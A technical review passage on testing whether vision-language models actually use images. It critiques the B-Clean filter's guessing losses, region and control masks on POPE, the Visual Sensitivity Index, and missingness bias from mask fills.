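Ben-Levi and colleagues trained probes, which are small classifiers, to recognise mirage-like answers from the activations of two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B. They labelled an answer given with the image as mirage-like if the model gave the same answer without it, in much the same words. They labelled it as not mirage-like if the model replied that it couldn't tell without the image. To keep the probes from just learning topics, they had another model reword each question four times, and built pairs from questions where the rewording changed the label.

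Linear probes trained on these pairs used the models' main stream of activations to classify 57–75% of answers correctly, compared with 50% by chance. A classifier given only the words of the responses was correct 45–67% of the time. The probes were more accurate in every comparison, but sometimes only slightly (68.0% against 66.7% for Ovis on MedXpertQA). The activations therefore seem to contain some information that the words do not, though perhaps not much.

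Probes that received the difference between the activations with and without the image did far better, at 71–97%. That result is partly circular, because the label depends on whether the two responses resemble each other, and similar responses are likely to produce similar activations.

A more serious weakness of the label is that a model can use the image and still give the same answer it gives when the image is missing. Ahmed and colleagues point out that the study didn't test models with a wrong image, which could have distinguished those that use the image from those that answer based on assumptions.

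The argument for two mechanisms rests on differences between benchmarks. Ben-Levi and colleagues measured how much the question text helps a model towards the right answer a*:

PHI = log p(a* | question) − log p(a* | "What is the answer?")

Ovis averaged 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, 0.30 on MedXpertQA and −0.41 on VQA-RAD. If the logarithms are natural, a typical question multiplies the probability of the right answer by about 3.3 on MMMU-Pro and about 0.7 on VQA-RAD. Ben-Levi and colleagues infer that mirages on VQA-RAD must come from false internal pictures, because the text gives little help. But a low value also fits a model that has no internal picture and answers "yes" by default.

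The researchers call the two mechanisms a hypothesis and their evidence correlational. If the hypothesis is right, removing questions with revealing text will not stop a model from inventing what an image shows. The researchers didn't compare the two prompts, so their study can't establish why accuracy falls when a model is told to guess.

### How B-Clean filters a benchmark

Asadi and colleagues propose a filter called B-Clean for comparing a chosen group of models:

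1. Run each model on the whole benchmark without images, using the prompt that presumes an image, and list the questions it answers correctly.
2. Remove every question that appears on at least one model's list.
3. As an option, train a text-only model on the removed questions and on the benchmark's training set, if it has one. Then remove the questions that this model can answer too.
4. Run all the models with images on the questions that are left.

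They applied it without the optional step to GPT-5.1, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-3-Pro, and it removed about three quarters of each benchmark.

A filter that removes every question that at least one model answers correctly without the image would remove a large share of good questions by chance. Suppose that every question needs the image and that three models guess independently among four options. All three would miss a given question with probability 0.75³, or 42%, so the filter would remove the other 58%. With five options, it would remove 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. The loss grows with the number of models. With ten models and four options, the filter would remove 94%.

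| Benchmark | Questions | Kept | Removed (%) | Removed by pure guessing (%) | Removed if the models' actual successes were unrelated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | 1,042 | 240 | 77.0 | 49 | 79 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 2,000 | 514 | 74.3 | 49 | 82 |
| MMMU-Pro | 1,730 | 428 | 75.3 | 58 | 85 |

The models did better than chance, so some of their correct answers must have come from something other than guessing. The filter doesn't separate these from lucky guesses, because it treats a single lucky guess the same as an answer that the wording gives away.

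The last column is calculated from the models' actual accuracies without images, assuming that each model's successes are independent of the others'. If all three had been answering the same leaky questions, the removed set would be little larger than the longest single list, which on MicroVQA has 468 questions, or 45%. The 77% actually removed is close to the 79% expected if successes were independent. So there is little evidence that MicroVQA has a set of leaky questions that all three models could answer, and much of their success without images may be luck or peculiar to one model. On MedXpertQA-MM and MMMU-Pro the lists overlapped more, which is better evidence of leaks that all three models could use.

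### Scores and rankings after filtering

Accuracy with the images changed as follows:

| Model | MicroVQA (%) | MedXpertQA-MM (%) | MMMU-Pro (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 61.5 → 15.4 | 65.5 → 41.1 | 76.0 → 67.1 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 63.5 → 22.1 | 65.9 → 39.1 | 68.0 → 68.2 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 68.8 → 23.2 | 77.8 → 52.3 | 81.0 → 72.8 |

On MedXpertQA-MM and MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro swapped second and third place, while Gemini-3-Pro stayed first. Asadi and colleagues take this as a sign that correct answers given without the image had inflated some of the original scores. But the two models that swapped are now 2.0 points apart on MedXpertQA-MM and 1.1 points apart on MMMU-Pro, or about ten and five questions, so another sample could easily reverse their order.

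GPT-5.1's loss of an eight-point lead on MMMU-Pro is harder to attribute to sampling, but the inflation argument doesn't explain it well. Without images, GPT-5.1 answered 829 of the questions correctly and Gemini-2.5-Pro answered 858, so GPT-5.1 had fewer such answers to lose. The argument fits MedXpertQA-MM better, because Gemini-2.5-Pro answered more of those questions correctly without images and then fell behind.

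GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the filtered MicroVQA, below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. It answered 37 of 240 questions correctly, where guessing would give 48 on average. Selection is a likelier explanation than luck, though pure guessing would produce a score that low about one time in twenty. The filter kept only questions that GPT-5.1 had got wrong without the image, so it is wrong again whenever it gives the same answer with the image. If it did this on 60% of the questions and read the image well enough to get 40% of the others right, it would score 16%. A model that always repeated its answer would score zero, so 20% is not the right baseline for the filtered questions.

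The questions kept are therefore not a fair sample of those that need the image. Unusually many have wording that points to a wrong answer, so the filtered benchmark partly tests whether a model can override what it expects from the text. Unusually many are probably also faulty. If the answer key is wrong, a model that works out the true answer from the text is marked wrong, and the filter keeps the question. Yuan and colleagues found 695 questions in their collection that none of 12 models could answer with the images, and human reviewers confirmed faults in 27.8% of them.

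B-Clean also removes most of the evidence that GPT-5.1 uses the images. By the reported figures, the images raised its total on the full MicroVQA by about 185 correct answers. On the 802 questions that B-Clean removed, it got 456 right without the images and about 604 with them. Those questions therefore account for about 148 of the 185 extra correct answers, or 80%.

Asadi and colleagues warn that B-Clean may leave some questions that models can answer without the image. They also caution that the filtered scores are not absolute measures of ability, that they are not comparable with the scores of models that took no part in the filtering, and that high removal rates don't necessarily mean a benchmark is poor. They attribute these rates to causes such as leaked data, the statistics of the questions and the frequency of medical conditions, but don't list lucky guesses among them.

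### Filters that lose fewer good questions

A benchmark cleaned with one model may need cleaning again for a stronger one. Ovcharov removed the examination questions that Haiku could answer from the options alone in at least five of eight orders of the options. On the remaining 8,128 questions, Haiku scored 20.4%, below the chance level of 25%, but GPT-5.6 scored 51.5% without seeing the questions. Designers should at least name the models they used for screening. *HumanSightBench* (2026) reports that its questions depend on the models that screened them but doesn't identify those models, so readers can't tell whether the screening put any of the tested models at a disadvantage.

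Averaging over many answers reduces the effect of luck. Yuan and colleagues removed a four-option question only if more than half of the 40 answers from their five models were right. If all 40 were independent guesses, this would happen to about one question in 5,700. If each model instead picked one option arbitrarily and repeated it, at least three of the five would have to be right, which would happen to about 10% of questions. The true figure is probably between these, and even 10% is far below the 58% of questions that B-Clean would remove if its three models guessed. *Hierarchical Compression of Vision-Language Model Benchmarks* (2026) similarly removes a question if its average score without the image is at least two thirds.

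The ranking of 27 models hardly changed after Yuan and colleagues applied all their filters (rank correlation 0.98). However, the models ranged from very small to very large, and models with similar scores can still swap places even when the correlation is that high.

Every filter should be compared with random removal, because shrinking a benchmark can itself change the scores. Brown and colleagues used hand-written rules to remove 54% of VSI-Bench. For a model trained on similar questions, accuracy without the videos fell from 44.7% to 32.0%, and the gap between its scores with and without them widened from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Removing the same number of questions at random left the gap at 12.4 on average. A filter that targets regularities in the questions does little when models answer from knowledge. On MMMU, removing 100 questions with an automatic version of the method changed the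 gap no more than random removal could.

Strict filters can also leave too few questions to test with. *From Accuracy to Visual Dependence* (2026) reports this problem for questions about traffic videos. Its filter favoured questions that need the video, which greatly increased the measured benefit of seeing the video but left few questions.

Designers can repair questions instead of deleting them. Kołos and colleagues replaced implausible wrong options, added choices such as "none of the above", or made the question open-ended. But repairs can overcorrect. When Ovcharov rewrote the wrong options, accuracy from the options alone fell to 16.8%, which is below chance. The options therefore still gave information about the answer, and a model could learn to avoid the one that looks most plausible. Pairing each question with two images that require different answers, as Goyal and colleagues did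 for VQA v2, is safer because the designer doesn't have to identify what gives the answer away.

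## What happens when only the relevant part of the image is covered?

Removing the whole image shows whether a model needs a picture to answer a question, but not which part of the picture it needs. A model asked about the colour of a London bus might read the colour off the bus, or it might recognise the street and answer "red". A region mask can help distinguish the two by covering the bus and leaving the street visible.

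### From a question to a mask

Lan and colleagues made their region masks with a chain of existing tools. For a POPE question about whether a picture contains a baseball glove, the chain works as follows:

1. A language model, GPT-5, picks out the object that the question names.
2. Grounding DINO, a detector that accepts free text, looks for a baseball glove and returns a rectangle around it, known as a bounding box.
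3. SAM2, a segmentation model, traces the glove's outline inside the box, pixel by pixel.
4. A script paints either the outlined object or the whole box black.
5. The vision-language model receives the altered picture with the original question.

An error early in the chain may not be visible in the final score. If the detector misses a second glove, "yes" is still the right answer after masking. If it draws the box around a handbag, the model's answer doesn't show how it responds when gloves are hidden. Lan and colleagues therefore discarded questions about several objects, pictures in which the detector found nothing, and empty outlines.

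They also used only questions whose right answer is "yes", since an absent object can't be covered. That left 149 of their 300 POPE questions, and 117 after filtering and manual checks. A detector can find and outline the remaining objects cleanly, so they may also be easier than average for a vision-language model to recognise.

### The control mask

A black patch hides part of the scene, adds a strange object to it, and makes the picture unlike the model's training images. Any of these effects could change the answer, wherever the patch is, so a change after masking may not be due to the particular region covered.

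A tester can allow for this with a control mask, a patch of the same size, shape and fill over a part of the same picture that has no bearing on the question. Then

region effect = share of answers that change under the relevant mask − share that change under the control mask.

Suppose that covering the bus changes 40% of answers and covering an equal area of road changes 25%. The region effect is 15 points, and a tester without the control would have reported 40. For a single question, the two masks can give four results:

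| Relevant region covered | Control region covered | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Answer changes | Answer stays | The answer depends on the relevant region |
| Answer changes | Answer changes | Any patch disturbs the model |
| Answer stays | Answer stays | The rest of the picture or the wording is enough |
| Answer stays | Answer changes | The "irrelevant" region contained useful context, or the pipeline covered the wrong object |

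The control patch's position matters as well as its size, because photographers tend to put the subject in the middle and a patch in a corner may be too mild a comparison. If the model's answers vary from run to run, the tester should also repeat the unmasked test to find out how many answers change without a mask.

*What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) applies the same subtraction inside a model, masking attention instead of pixels. On pictures made of a two-by-two grid, its method stops selected attention heads (components that pass information between tokens) from reading one cell, and compares the result with the result of blocking another cell of equal size, so the general effects of masking cancel out.

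Equal-sized masks also let researchers compare models with people. In *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI Models* (2026), black patches covered about a third of each of 200 pictures, in one of three positions. Models and 60 people described the masked pictures, with 20 people assigned to each position so that nobody saw the same picture twice. The position that changes a description most shows which region the describer depends on, so researchers can check whether models and people depend on the same one.

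Some evidence suggests that it matters which part of the image is masked. *VAUQ* (2026) proposes a way for a model to judge its own answers, partly by how much they depend on the image. Masking the region that contained the evidence gave a better signal than blanking the whole image, and masking at random gave a worse signal than either.

### Covered, boxed and swapped objects

Lan and colleagues began by deleting a random 75% of the image tokens on POPE, which lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B by only about 3%. Qwen3-VL-32B and Gemma-3-12B did slightly better with a quarter of the tokens deleted than with all of them.

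Blacking out 75% of the picture itself lowered the first two models' scores by 18 points each. Mixing between patches in the encoder probably explains part of the difference. The pattern of removal may matter too, since random deletion leaves some tokens from every part of the picture, while the blackout covers one continuous area.

Neither method was aimed at the object in the question. The region masks were, and they gave these results on POPE, where every question had the right answer "yes" before the edit:

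| Model | Original: "yes" (%) | Object covered (%) | Box covered (%) | Object swapped (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96 | 90 | 74 | 35 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99 | 94 | 84 | 34 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93 | 75 | 44 | 27 |
| InternVL3-8B | 97 | 80 | 57 | 37 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96 | 83 | 59 | 50 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97 | 87 | 71 | 63 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 94 | 67 | 46 | not reported |

For the last column, Gemini-3 edited each picture to replace the object with an unrelated one, and the researchers checked the results by hand.

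Lan and colleagues treat a lower share of "yes" answers as better in all three edited conditions. This is clearly right for the swap, where something else replaces the object, but less clear for the masks. If a black patch covers a glove on a baseball player's hand, "yes" is a sensible guess, and the honest answer is that the glove is hidden. A mask that follows the glove's outline also gives a clue through its shape.

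The swap is therefore more informative about mistakes. Qwen3-VL-8B said "yes" to 84% of the questions with the box covered but only 34% after the swap, so most of its "yes" answers about covered objects were probably guesses that change when the picture contradicts them. LLaVA-1.5-7B's rate fell only from 71% to 63%. Even the best model was wrong about more than a quarter of the swapped objects.

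MME, another set of yes/no questions, gave much larger drops. For Qwen3-VL-32B, the share of "yes" answers fell from 83% to 59% with the object covered and 28% with the box covered. Across the seven models, the share was between 20% and 45% with the box covered. The drops are probably larger because MME also includes questions about details such as colour and number, which are harder to guess from the surroundings than whether an object is present.

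On A-OKVQA, whose questions require world knowledge as well as the image, the same model fell from 90% to 80% and 74%. These figures are almost certainly accuracies, although Lan and colleagues call them yes rates too. For all seven models, the starting figure is identical to the accuracy they report elsewhere for A-OKVQA.

The box always had a larger effect than the outline, which Lan and colleagues attribute to the loss of the object's silhouette and immediate surroundings. The box also covers more of the picture, and without a control mask nobody can say how much of the drop comes from that. Their own figures suggest that area matters. In a version of POPE that also offered "unknown" as an answer, which Qwen3-VL-8B never chose, blacking out the top half of every picture lowered its share of "yes" on the positive questions from 95% to 74%. That is a bigger fall than it showed when a box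 covered the object itself. (The half-picture mask must have hidden many of the objects entirely, so it isn't a proper control either.)

### The decision margin

A yes/no answer can stay the same while the model becomes much less sure of it. Lan and colleagues measured this with the decision margin,

Δ = log p(yes) − log p(no),

where the two probabilities are those that the model gives to "yes" and "no" as the first token of its answer. A positive margin means that "yes" is more likely, and zero means that the two are equal. Raising e to the power of the margin gives the odds of "yes" against "no".

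Lan and colleagues report these averages for the POPE questions whose right answer is "yes", without saying which model they come from:

| Picture | Mean margin | Odds at that margin | Mean p(yes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.56 | 96 to 1 | 0.93 |
| Object covered | 2.20 | 9 to 1 | 0.77 |
| Box covered | 1.14 | 3 to 1 | 0.61 |
| Object swapped | 1.05 | 3 to 1 | 0.60 |
| All black | −0.14 | 0.9 to 1 | 0.47 |

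Covering the object cut the typical odds of "yes" from 96:1 to 9:1. The model still answers "yes" at 9:1, so a tester who recorded only the answers would see no change. The margin fell on 86% of the questions, and by more than one on 62%. A person who saw a patch where the glove had been would also become less sure without switching to "no", so the drop in the margin is evidence that the model uses the covered region.

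The swap result is more worrying. The margin should fall well below zero when something else replaces the object in the picture, but on average it stayed about as high as when the box was black. The model apparently detects that the object is missing but doesn't use the replacement as evidence against the object's presence.

Lan and colleagues also asked the models to list the likely objects in the picture, and measured how highly the object's name ranked as the first token of the reply. Its median rank was 85 with the original pictures and 458 after the swap. They conclude from the low starting rank that models represent the object only weakly. That doesn't follow, because a list can begin with any object in the scene, or with a word like "the". The drop in rank is better evidence, and it suggests that the object did affect the output.

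They attribute the weak effect of masks to image tokens becoming more alike in the later layers of the encoder. By layer 23, tokens from different parts of the picture are nearly the same. But the images were masked before encoding, so mixing inside the encoder can't have restored the hidden pixels. It could only have made the black area less distinct from the rest.

### The Visual Sensitivity Index

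The decision margin works for two possible answers. Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, proposes a measure for any question, the Visual Sensitivity Index (VSI). It compares the probabilities that the model gives to the next token with the original picture, p, and with the relevant region blurred, p′:

VSI = Σ p(t) log [p(t) / p′(t)],

where the sum is over the 50 most likely tokens. This is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero if the blur makes no difference.

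Zhang calls a question insensitive if its VSI is below 0.05, which allows fairly large changes. With natural logarithms, a fall in p(yes) from 99% to 93% gives a VSI of 0.04, although the decision margin drops from 4.6 to 2.6. The drop that Lan and colleagues found when they covered the object, which was only slightly larger, could fall on either side of this threshold. A fall from just above 50% to 35% also counts as insensitive, even though it changes the answer.

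Across six models and three benchmarks, Zhang found that between 40% and 97% of questions were insensitive to blurring the relevant region. The benchmarks were POPE; MMVP, which asks about basic visual features; and HallusionBench, which has many charts and illusions. For one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on 200 questions, the insensitive share was 41.5% with the region blurred, 42.0% with a solid patch over it, and about 6% with the whole picture blurred.

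The contrast with whole-image blur shows that the model responds to the picture. Blurring everything removes far more than blurring one object, so the contrast doesn't show that the model ignores the region. Zhang didn't report a control mask of equal size. The low sensitivity might come from a scene that reveals the answer, a misplaced box, or a blurred object that is still recognisable. HallusionBench usually had the most insensitive questions, and Zhang says region blur works poorly on its figures and diagrams. The detector found no box for about 19% of HallusionBench questions.

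A software problem may also have affected some of the figures. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 333 of 500 POPE questions by repeating one meaningless token endlessly, and Qwen3-VL-8B did so on 141. Zhang excluded these replies when calculating accuracy but kept the questions when calculating the VSI. If a model produced the same junk whatever image it was given, its VSI would be low for reasons unrelated to vision. The two LLaVA models and Idefics3 had no such replies on POPE and also had many insensitive questions, so this can't be the main explanation.

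Low sensitivity sometimes went with more errors and sometimes with fewer. On POPE, Qwen3-VL-8B got 10.5% of its least sensitive fifth of questions wrong and none of its most sensitive fifth. On MMVP, the corresponding error rates were 15.0% and 25.0%. The VSI best predicted Qwen2.5-VL-32B's errors on maths and science questions from MMStar, where a randomly chosen wrong answer had a lower VSI than a randomly chosen right one about 85% of the time. But the MMStar results used whole-image blur and only 34 and 46 questions. On the other three benchmarks, the model's confidence in its answer was the best predictor in 10 of the 18 model-benchmark pairs that Zhang compared.

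### Detecting a blur and knowing the answer

Zhang then tested where the information is lost, using the 83 insensitive questions out of Qwen3-VL-8B's 200. For each of the six models, Zhang trained a linear probe on its vision encoder's output to tell the original pictures from those with a blurred region. The probes were right 72–79% of the time (chance is 50%), but blurring changed the models' most likely answer token on only 2–11% of the same questions.

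Zhang concludes that the encoder carries the information but that it often fails to reach the answer. The probe result does not establish that conclusion. It shows that the encoder's output differs when part of the image is blurred, but an encoder could register the blur without representing what was blurred. Registering the blur also doesn't always require a new answer. If the question is whether there is a bus, and the blurred shape is still plainly a bus, a good model will register the blur and still answer "yes".

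The size of the reported gap is also misleading. Zhang subtracts the share of changed answers from the probe's accuracy and gets gaps between 0.66 and 0.71. A probe that guessed at random would produce a gap of about 0.48 for Qwen3-VL-8B, because its accuracy would be 0.50 and the share of changed answers was 0.024. That share was bound to be low for this model because Zhang selected questions on which its output hardly changed.

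The same kind of probe was right 86–91% of the time on questions with a high VSI. Zhang takes this as a sign that the probes work well. It may also mean that the blur was less noticeable in the insensitive pictures, perhaps because the regions were smaller or had little detail to begin with.

A better probe would read the answer itself. Zhou and colleagues used ordinary photographs to train probes that read a count (1 to 9) from each layer of the language model. They then applied the probes to pictures that contradict expectations, such as an ostrich edited to have three legs. Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave the right count for 138 of 197 ordinary pictures but for only 6 of the edited versions. For 131 of those 138 pictures, it gave the same count for the edited version as for the ordinary one.

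When the model wrongly gave the expected count, the probes often assigned the true count a probability above 50% at one or more intermediate layers. This happened in 49.8% of these errors for the 3B model and 62.5% for the 7B model. Because the search covered several layers, a probe whose estimate wavered between two and three legs might sometimes have exceeded 50% by chance. Zhou and colleagues counted only layers whose probes were over 90% accurate on held-out photographs, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

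They also copied the 3B model's internal state for the edited picture into its run on the ordinary one. Copying it in the middle layers had almost no effect on the output. In the last layers it moved the output towards the true count, but only by 0.30 in log-odds, which multiplies the odds by about 1.35. This comes much closer to showing that a model has the answer but barely uses it, at least for counting in edited pictures.

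### Questions about absent objects

Suppose the question is whether the picture contains a spoon, and it doesn't. Covering part of the picture won't add a spoon, so a model that answered "no" should answer "no" again. (A solid patch might hide a spoon, but the question is about what the picture shows.) A model with perfect vision would have a low VSI on such questions.

About half of POPE's questions ask about objects that are not in the image. In Lan and colleagues' sample, 151 of 300 questions had the answer "no". Zhang kept these questions and found that 42% of POPE questions were insensitive on average. These figures are close enough that questions about absent objects could account for most of the insensitivity on POPE. The detector should have found nothing to blur for those questions, but it returned a box for more than 97% of all POPE questions, so it apparently drew boxes around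 other things.

This might also explain why different models were insensitive to the same questions. Zhang found that the models' VSI rankings agreed more than expected by chance, with a mean rank correlation of 0.40, and concluded that insensitivity is a property of the question. The correlation was highest on POPE, at 0.55, as one would expect if all the models kept answering "no" about objects that weren't there.

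This can't be the full explanation, because Zhang also found visible objects that three models classified as absent with over 99% confidence, and blurring the objects made no difference. Separate VSI figures for "yes" and "no" questions would show how common such cases are.

A similar problem affects a result from Zhou and colleagues on RePOPE, a corrected version of POPE. They blurred the pictures in seven steps, until no outlines were visible. About half the answers never changed, and 93.3% of those were right, while overall accuracy fell from 92.7% to 56.8%. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that the benchmark rewards answers that don't respond to visual detail. But a model that says "no" whenever it can't make out the object would produce similar numbers. Its original "no" answers, most of them correct, would stay the same, and its "yes" answers would change. Some models do behave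 this way. In Lan and colleagues' tests, four of the seven models answered "no" to all 300 POPE questions when given a completely black picture.

### Masks and written reasoning

Chaturvedi, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *Peek-a-Boo Reasoning*, tested how covering a region of an image changes a model's step-by-step reasoning as well as its answer. They call this method contrastive region masking. They used 1,611 items from VisArgs, a dataset of pictures that make an argument, such as advertisements. People had already marked the relevant regions, so no detector was needed. Each model wrote out its reasoning and gave a short answer, first with the full picture and then with a region covered. The researchers used a text-similarity model to check whether the answer and each reasoning step had changed.

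One advertisement shows a boy on a sofa in a forest, looking at a panda with a laptop. When a black rectangle covered the panda, the model mistook the rectangle for a television and inferred that the boy was watching it, so the mask added false evidence as well as hiding the panda.

This study did include a control. The researchers also masked regions that were some distance from the relevant one:

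| Model | Answer changed, relevant mask (%) | Answer changed, other mask (%) | Difference (points) | Reasoning changed, relevant mask (%) | Reasoning changed, other mask (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-1.5-Flash | 58.8 | 26.7 | 32 | 79.1 | 79.0 |
| GPT-4o | 74.7 | 58.0 | 17 | 92.9 | 92.8 |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 75.7 | 55.4 | 20 | 93.7 | 93.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 85.7 | 75.5 | 10 | 95.6 | 95.6 |

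Gemini-1.5-Flash's answers depended most specifically on the marked regions. It had the fewest changed answers under either mask but the largest difference between the two. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had the smallest difference, even though covering the relevant region changed 86% of its answers, the most of any model.

The changes in reasoning were practically the same under both masks, so they can't be used to tell whether the relevant region mattered. The similarity is probably due to the measure, which counted a whole explanation as changed if any one step differed. If each step had an 80% chance of staying similar, a 12-step explanation would stay similar throughout only 7% of the time. The models also wrote their reasoning with some randomness, so a second run on the unmasked picture would have produced changes too.

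The difference in answers is more convincing, but the control has weaknesses. Chaturvedi and colleagues don't state the size of the other masks, and they acknowledge that these could still cover something relevant. The similarity test may also have counted a reworded answer as a changed one. When they asked for a final answer, they also mentioned that the image was masked, which could have prompted a different answer wherever the mask was. This may help explain why so many answers changed even when the relevant region was visible.

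### Masks without a target

Zhou and colleagues ran the largest of these masking tests, on 42,078 questions from twelve benchmarks. They divided each picture into an eight-by-eight grid and painted 25%, 50% and then 75% of the cells grey. A cell covered at one level stayed covered at the next. An answer counted as unchanged only if it matched the answer for the original picture at all three levels.

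| Model | Accuracy, original pictures (%) | Answers unchanged by all masks (%) | Accuracy of unchanged answers (%) | Accuracy without images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 65.0 | 48.1 | 74.4 | 34.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 68.1 | 53.4 | 76.6 | 37.8 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B | 54.7 | 65.0 | 57.6 | 34.2 |

Correct answers changed less often than wrong ones when the relevant part of the image was covered. For the 3B model, 74.4% of the unchanged answers were correct, while about 56% of the answers that changed had been correct with the original images. The model may still have had enough visual information to answer, or its correct answers may have come from the wording of the question.

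The no-image results help a little to separate these. Without any picture, the three models gave their original answers 43.8%, 45.1% and 46.9% of the time. So at least 18% of LLaVA's answers stayed the same under the masks but changed when there was no picture, which means they depended on having a picture but not on seeing all of it. The minimum is 8% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 4% for the 3B model. The true shares could be much higher, because the totals don't show how many answers stayed the same in both tests.

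The masks also covered cells without regard to the question, so the relevant object was often still visible. When randomly placed grey cells cover 75% of the picture, an object that occupies four cells has a 69% chance of being at least partly visible. Zhou and colleagues accept that an unchanged answer can be justified when the object is still visible. Sorting the same results by whether the relevant object was covered would let many of these pictures serve as region masks or their controls, but the detector would first have to find the object in each picture.

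## What should replace the hidden part of the image?

A tester who removes a bus from a photograph has to put something in its place, whereas a word can simply be deleted from a sentence. Zhou and colleagues used grey cells, Lan and colleagues used black patches, and Zhang used blur. None of these is neutral, because each adds something to the picture or leaves part of the original behind.

| Replacement | What it adds | What it may leave behind |
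|---|---|---|
| Black or grey patch | A visible object with sharp edges | The position and rough size of what it hides |
| Patch cut to the object's outline | The same | The object's shape |
| Blur | An unnaturally soft area | Colour, rough shape and layout |
| Inpainting (scenery generated by software) | Invented evidence | Shadows and reflections that the software missed |
| Image tokens dropped after the encoder | A gap in the sequence | Information already mixed into neighbouring tokens |

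A fill that matches its surroundings is less conspicuous than a black one. *Beyond the Vision Encoder* (2025) divided composite images into 400 regions and painted them white, the background colour, one at a time. White works well on empty background, but a white square in the middle of a photograph stands out as much as a black one.

The shape of the patch matters as well as its colour. A glove-shaped patch suggests a glove, which may be one reason why Lan and colleagues' object masks had less effect than their boxes. Even a rectangle's proportions are a clue, since a tall, thin one is more likely to hide a person than a car.

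Inpainting avoids both problems by covering the object with plausible scenery. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) tests whether models notice that an essential part of a picture is missing. It used Nano Banana 2, an image-editing model, to remove most of the parts and a manual eraser tool to remove the rest, and people then rejected failed or unnatural edits. The models often reported the removed part as visible, which is clearly a mistake in a way that a guess about what a black patch hides is not. The dataset is small and was meant to show that the problem exists, not to rank models.

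The drawback is that the software decides what the new picture shows. If it replaces a bus with parked cars, the model may answer a question about the bus by describing a car. The software may also use what remains of the original. *How Do Inpainting Artifacts Propagate to Language?* (2026) studied the effect on captions when software reconstructed a region of each image that had been degraded in one of three ways. A hard mask removed everything in the region. The other two methods blurred it or lowered its detail by reducing it to four colours, shrinking and enlarging it, and compressing it heavily. Software that starts from a blurred bus may well paint another bus, so a tester who wants the bus gone should start from a hard mask.

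### Lost evidence or an unfamiliar picture

Masking can change a model's answer by removing evidence or by creating an unfamiliar picture that the model handles badly. Testers use control masks to distinguish between these two effects.

The second effect can be very large. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) trained the image classifier ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. Its accuracy was 76.68% on intact test photographs and fell to 0.5% when they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with a constant colour. They then trained new copies from scratch on photographs altered in this way, and these copies scored 63.53% on test photographs with the same alteration.

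So the remaining tenth of the pixels held enough evidence to classify most of the photographs. The original classifier lost 76 points, and retraining recovered 63 of them, which suggests that most of the loss came from the unfamiliar input. The 63 points are only a rough estimate of that effect, because the retrained classifier may have learned to use clues that the original ignored.

Hooker and colleagues used their remove and retrain (ROAR) method to check whether the pixels that an explanation method ranks as important really are important. They removed those pixels from both the training and test images, then trained a new model on the altered training images. ROAR is less suitable for measuring visual reliance because it shows what the new model can learn from the altered images rather than what the existing model uses. Retraining a large vision-language model for each kind of mask would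 also be extremely expensive.

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, gave the problem its usual name, missingness bias, which is the distortion in a model's output caused by how a tester represents missing content. When they blacked out square patches of ImageNet photographs, ResNet-50 increasingly gave a few unrelated answers, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". A photograph covered in black squares looks a little like a crossword, so the classifier was apparently responding to the mask. Its answers changed quickly even when the researchers covered the least relevant patches first. Once a quarter of the picture was black, most of its new answers had little to do with the original one.

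The fill colour also affected which parts of the picture seemed important. LIME, a common explanation method, hides regions of a picture and scores each one by how much the output changes. Jain and colleagues ran it on ResNet-50 with eight fill colours and compared the top-ranked regions for each pair. The rankings agreed little more than random ones would.

Their remedy was a vision transformer, which handles a picture as a set of patches and can run with some of them missing. They deleted the tokens for the hidden patches at the input, so they needed no fill. The transformer mostly kept its original answer with large parts of the picture gone, and when its answer changed, the new one was usually related to the old.

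When the tokens are deleted matters, because a vision transformer shares information between all its patches at every layer. Deleting them after the encoder, as in Lan and colleagues' tests, may leave information about the hidden part in the remaining tokens. Deleting them earlier requires access to the encoder, which the makers of commercial models don't provide. Even with an open model such as Qwen3-VL, a tester would probably have to remove patches in blocks of four to suit the merging network.

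Using a transformer doesn't solve the problem if the tester still blacks out pixels. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, describe a transformer that classifies brain scans. It recognised a tumour in the full scan but answered "healthy" when black patches covered other areas and left the tumour visible. Across many scans, masking pushed its answers towards "healthy", even when the researchers avoided masking the central patches, where tumours were most likely to be.

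### Measuring and correcting the bias

This consistent drift towards one answer is measurable. Let p(k) be the share of pictures for which the model gives answer k before masking, and p′(k) the share afterwards. Then

missingness bias = Σ p′(k) log [p′(k) / p(k)],

a KL divergence like the one in Zhang's sensitivity index, but computed on the totals for a whole dataset. If a model says "yes" to half of the questions before masking and to a fifth of them afterwards, the bias is 0.19 with natural logarithms.

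The measure has two weaknesses for masked-image tests. It is zero if equal numbers of answers change from "yes" to "no" and from "no" to "yes", however many change. It also counts a shift towards "no" as bias even when the masks hid the objects, so it is best to compute it with masks that cover only irrelevant regions.

Sridhar and colleagues correct the bias after the model has produced its scores. If z is the list of scores for the possible answers, the corrected scores are Wz + b, where W is a grid of numbers and b is a list of shifts. They choose W and b so that the corrected answer for a masked picture matches the model's answer for the full picture as often as possible. For a yes/no question, W and b contain only six numbers in total, and the model doesn't change. The bias varies in severity with how much of the picture is hidden, so they recommend a separate correction for each amount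 of masking. They tested the method on classifiers of medical images, on a language model and on tables of data, but not on a vision-language model.

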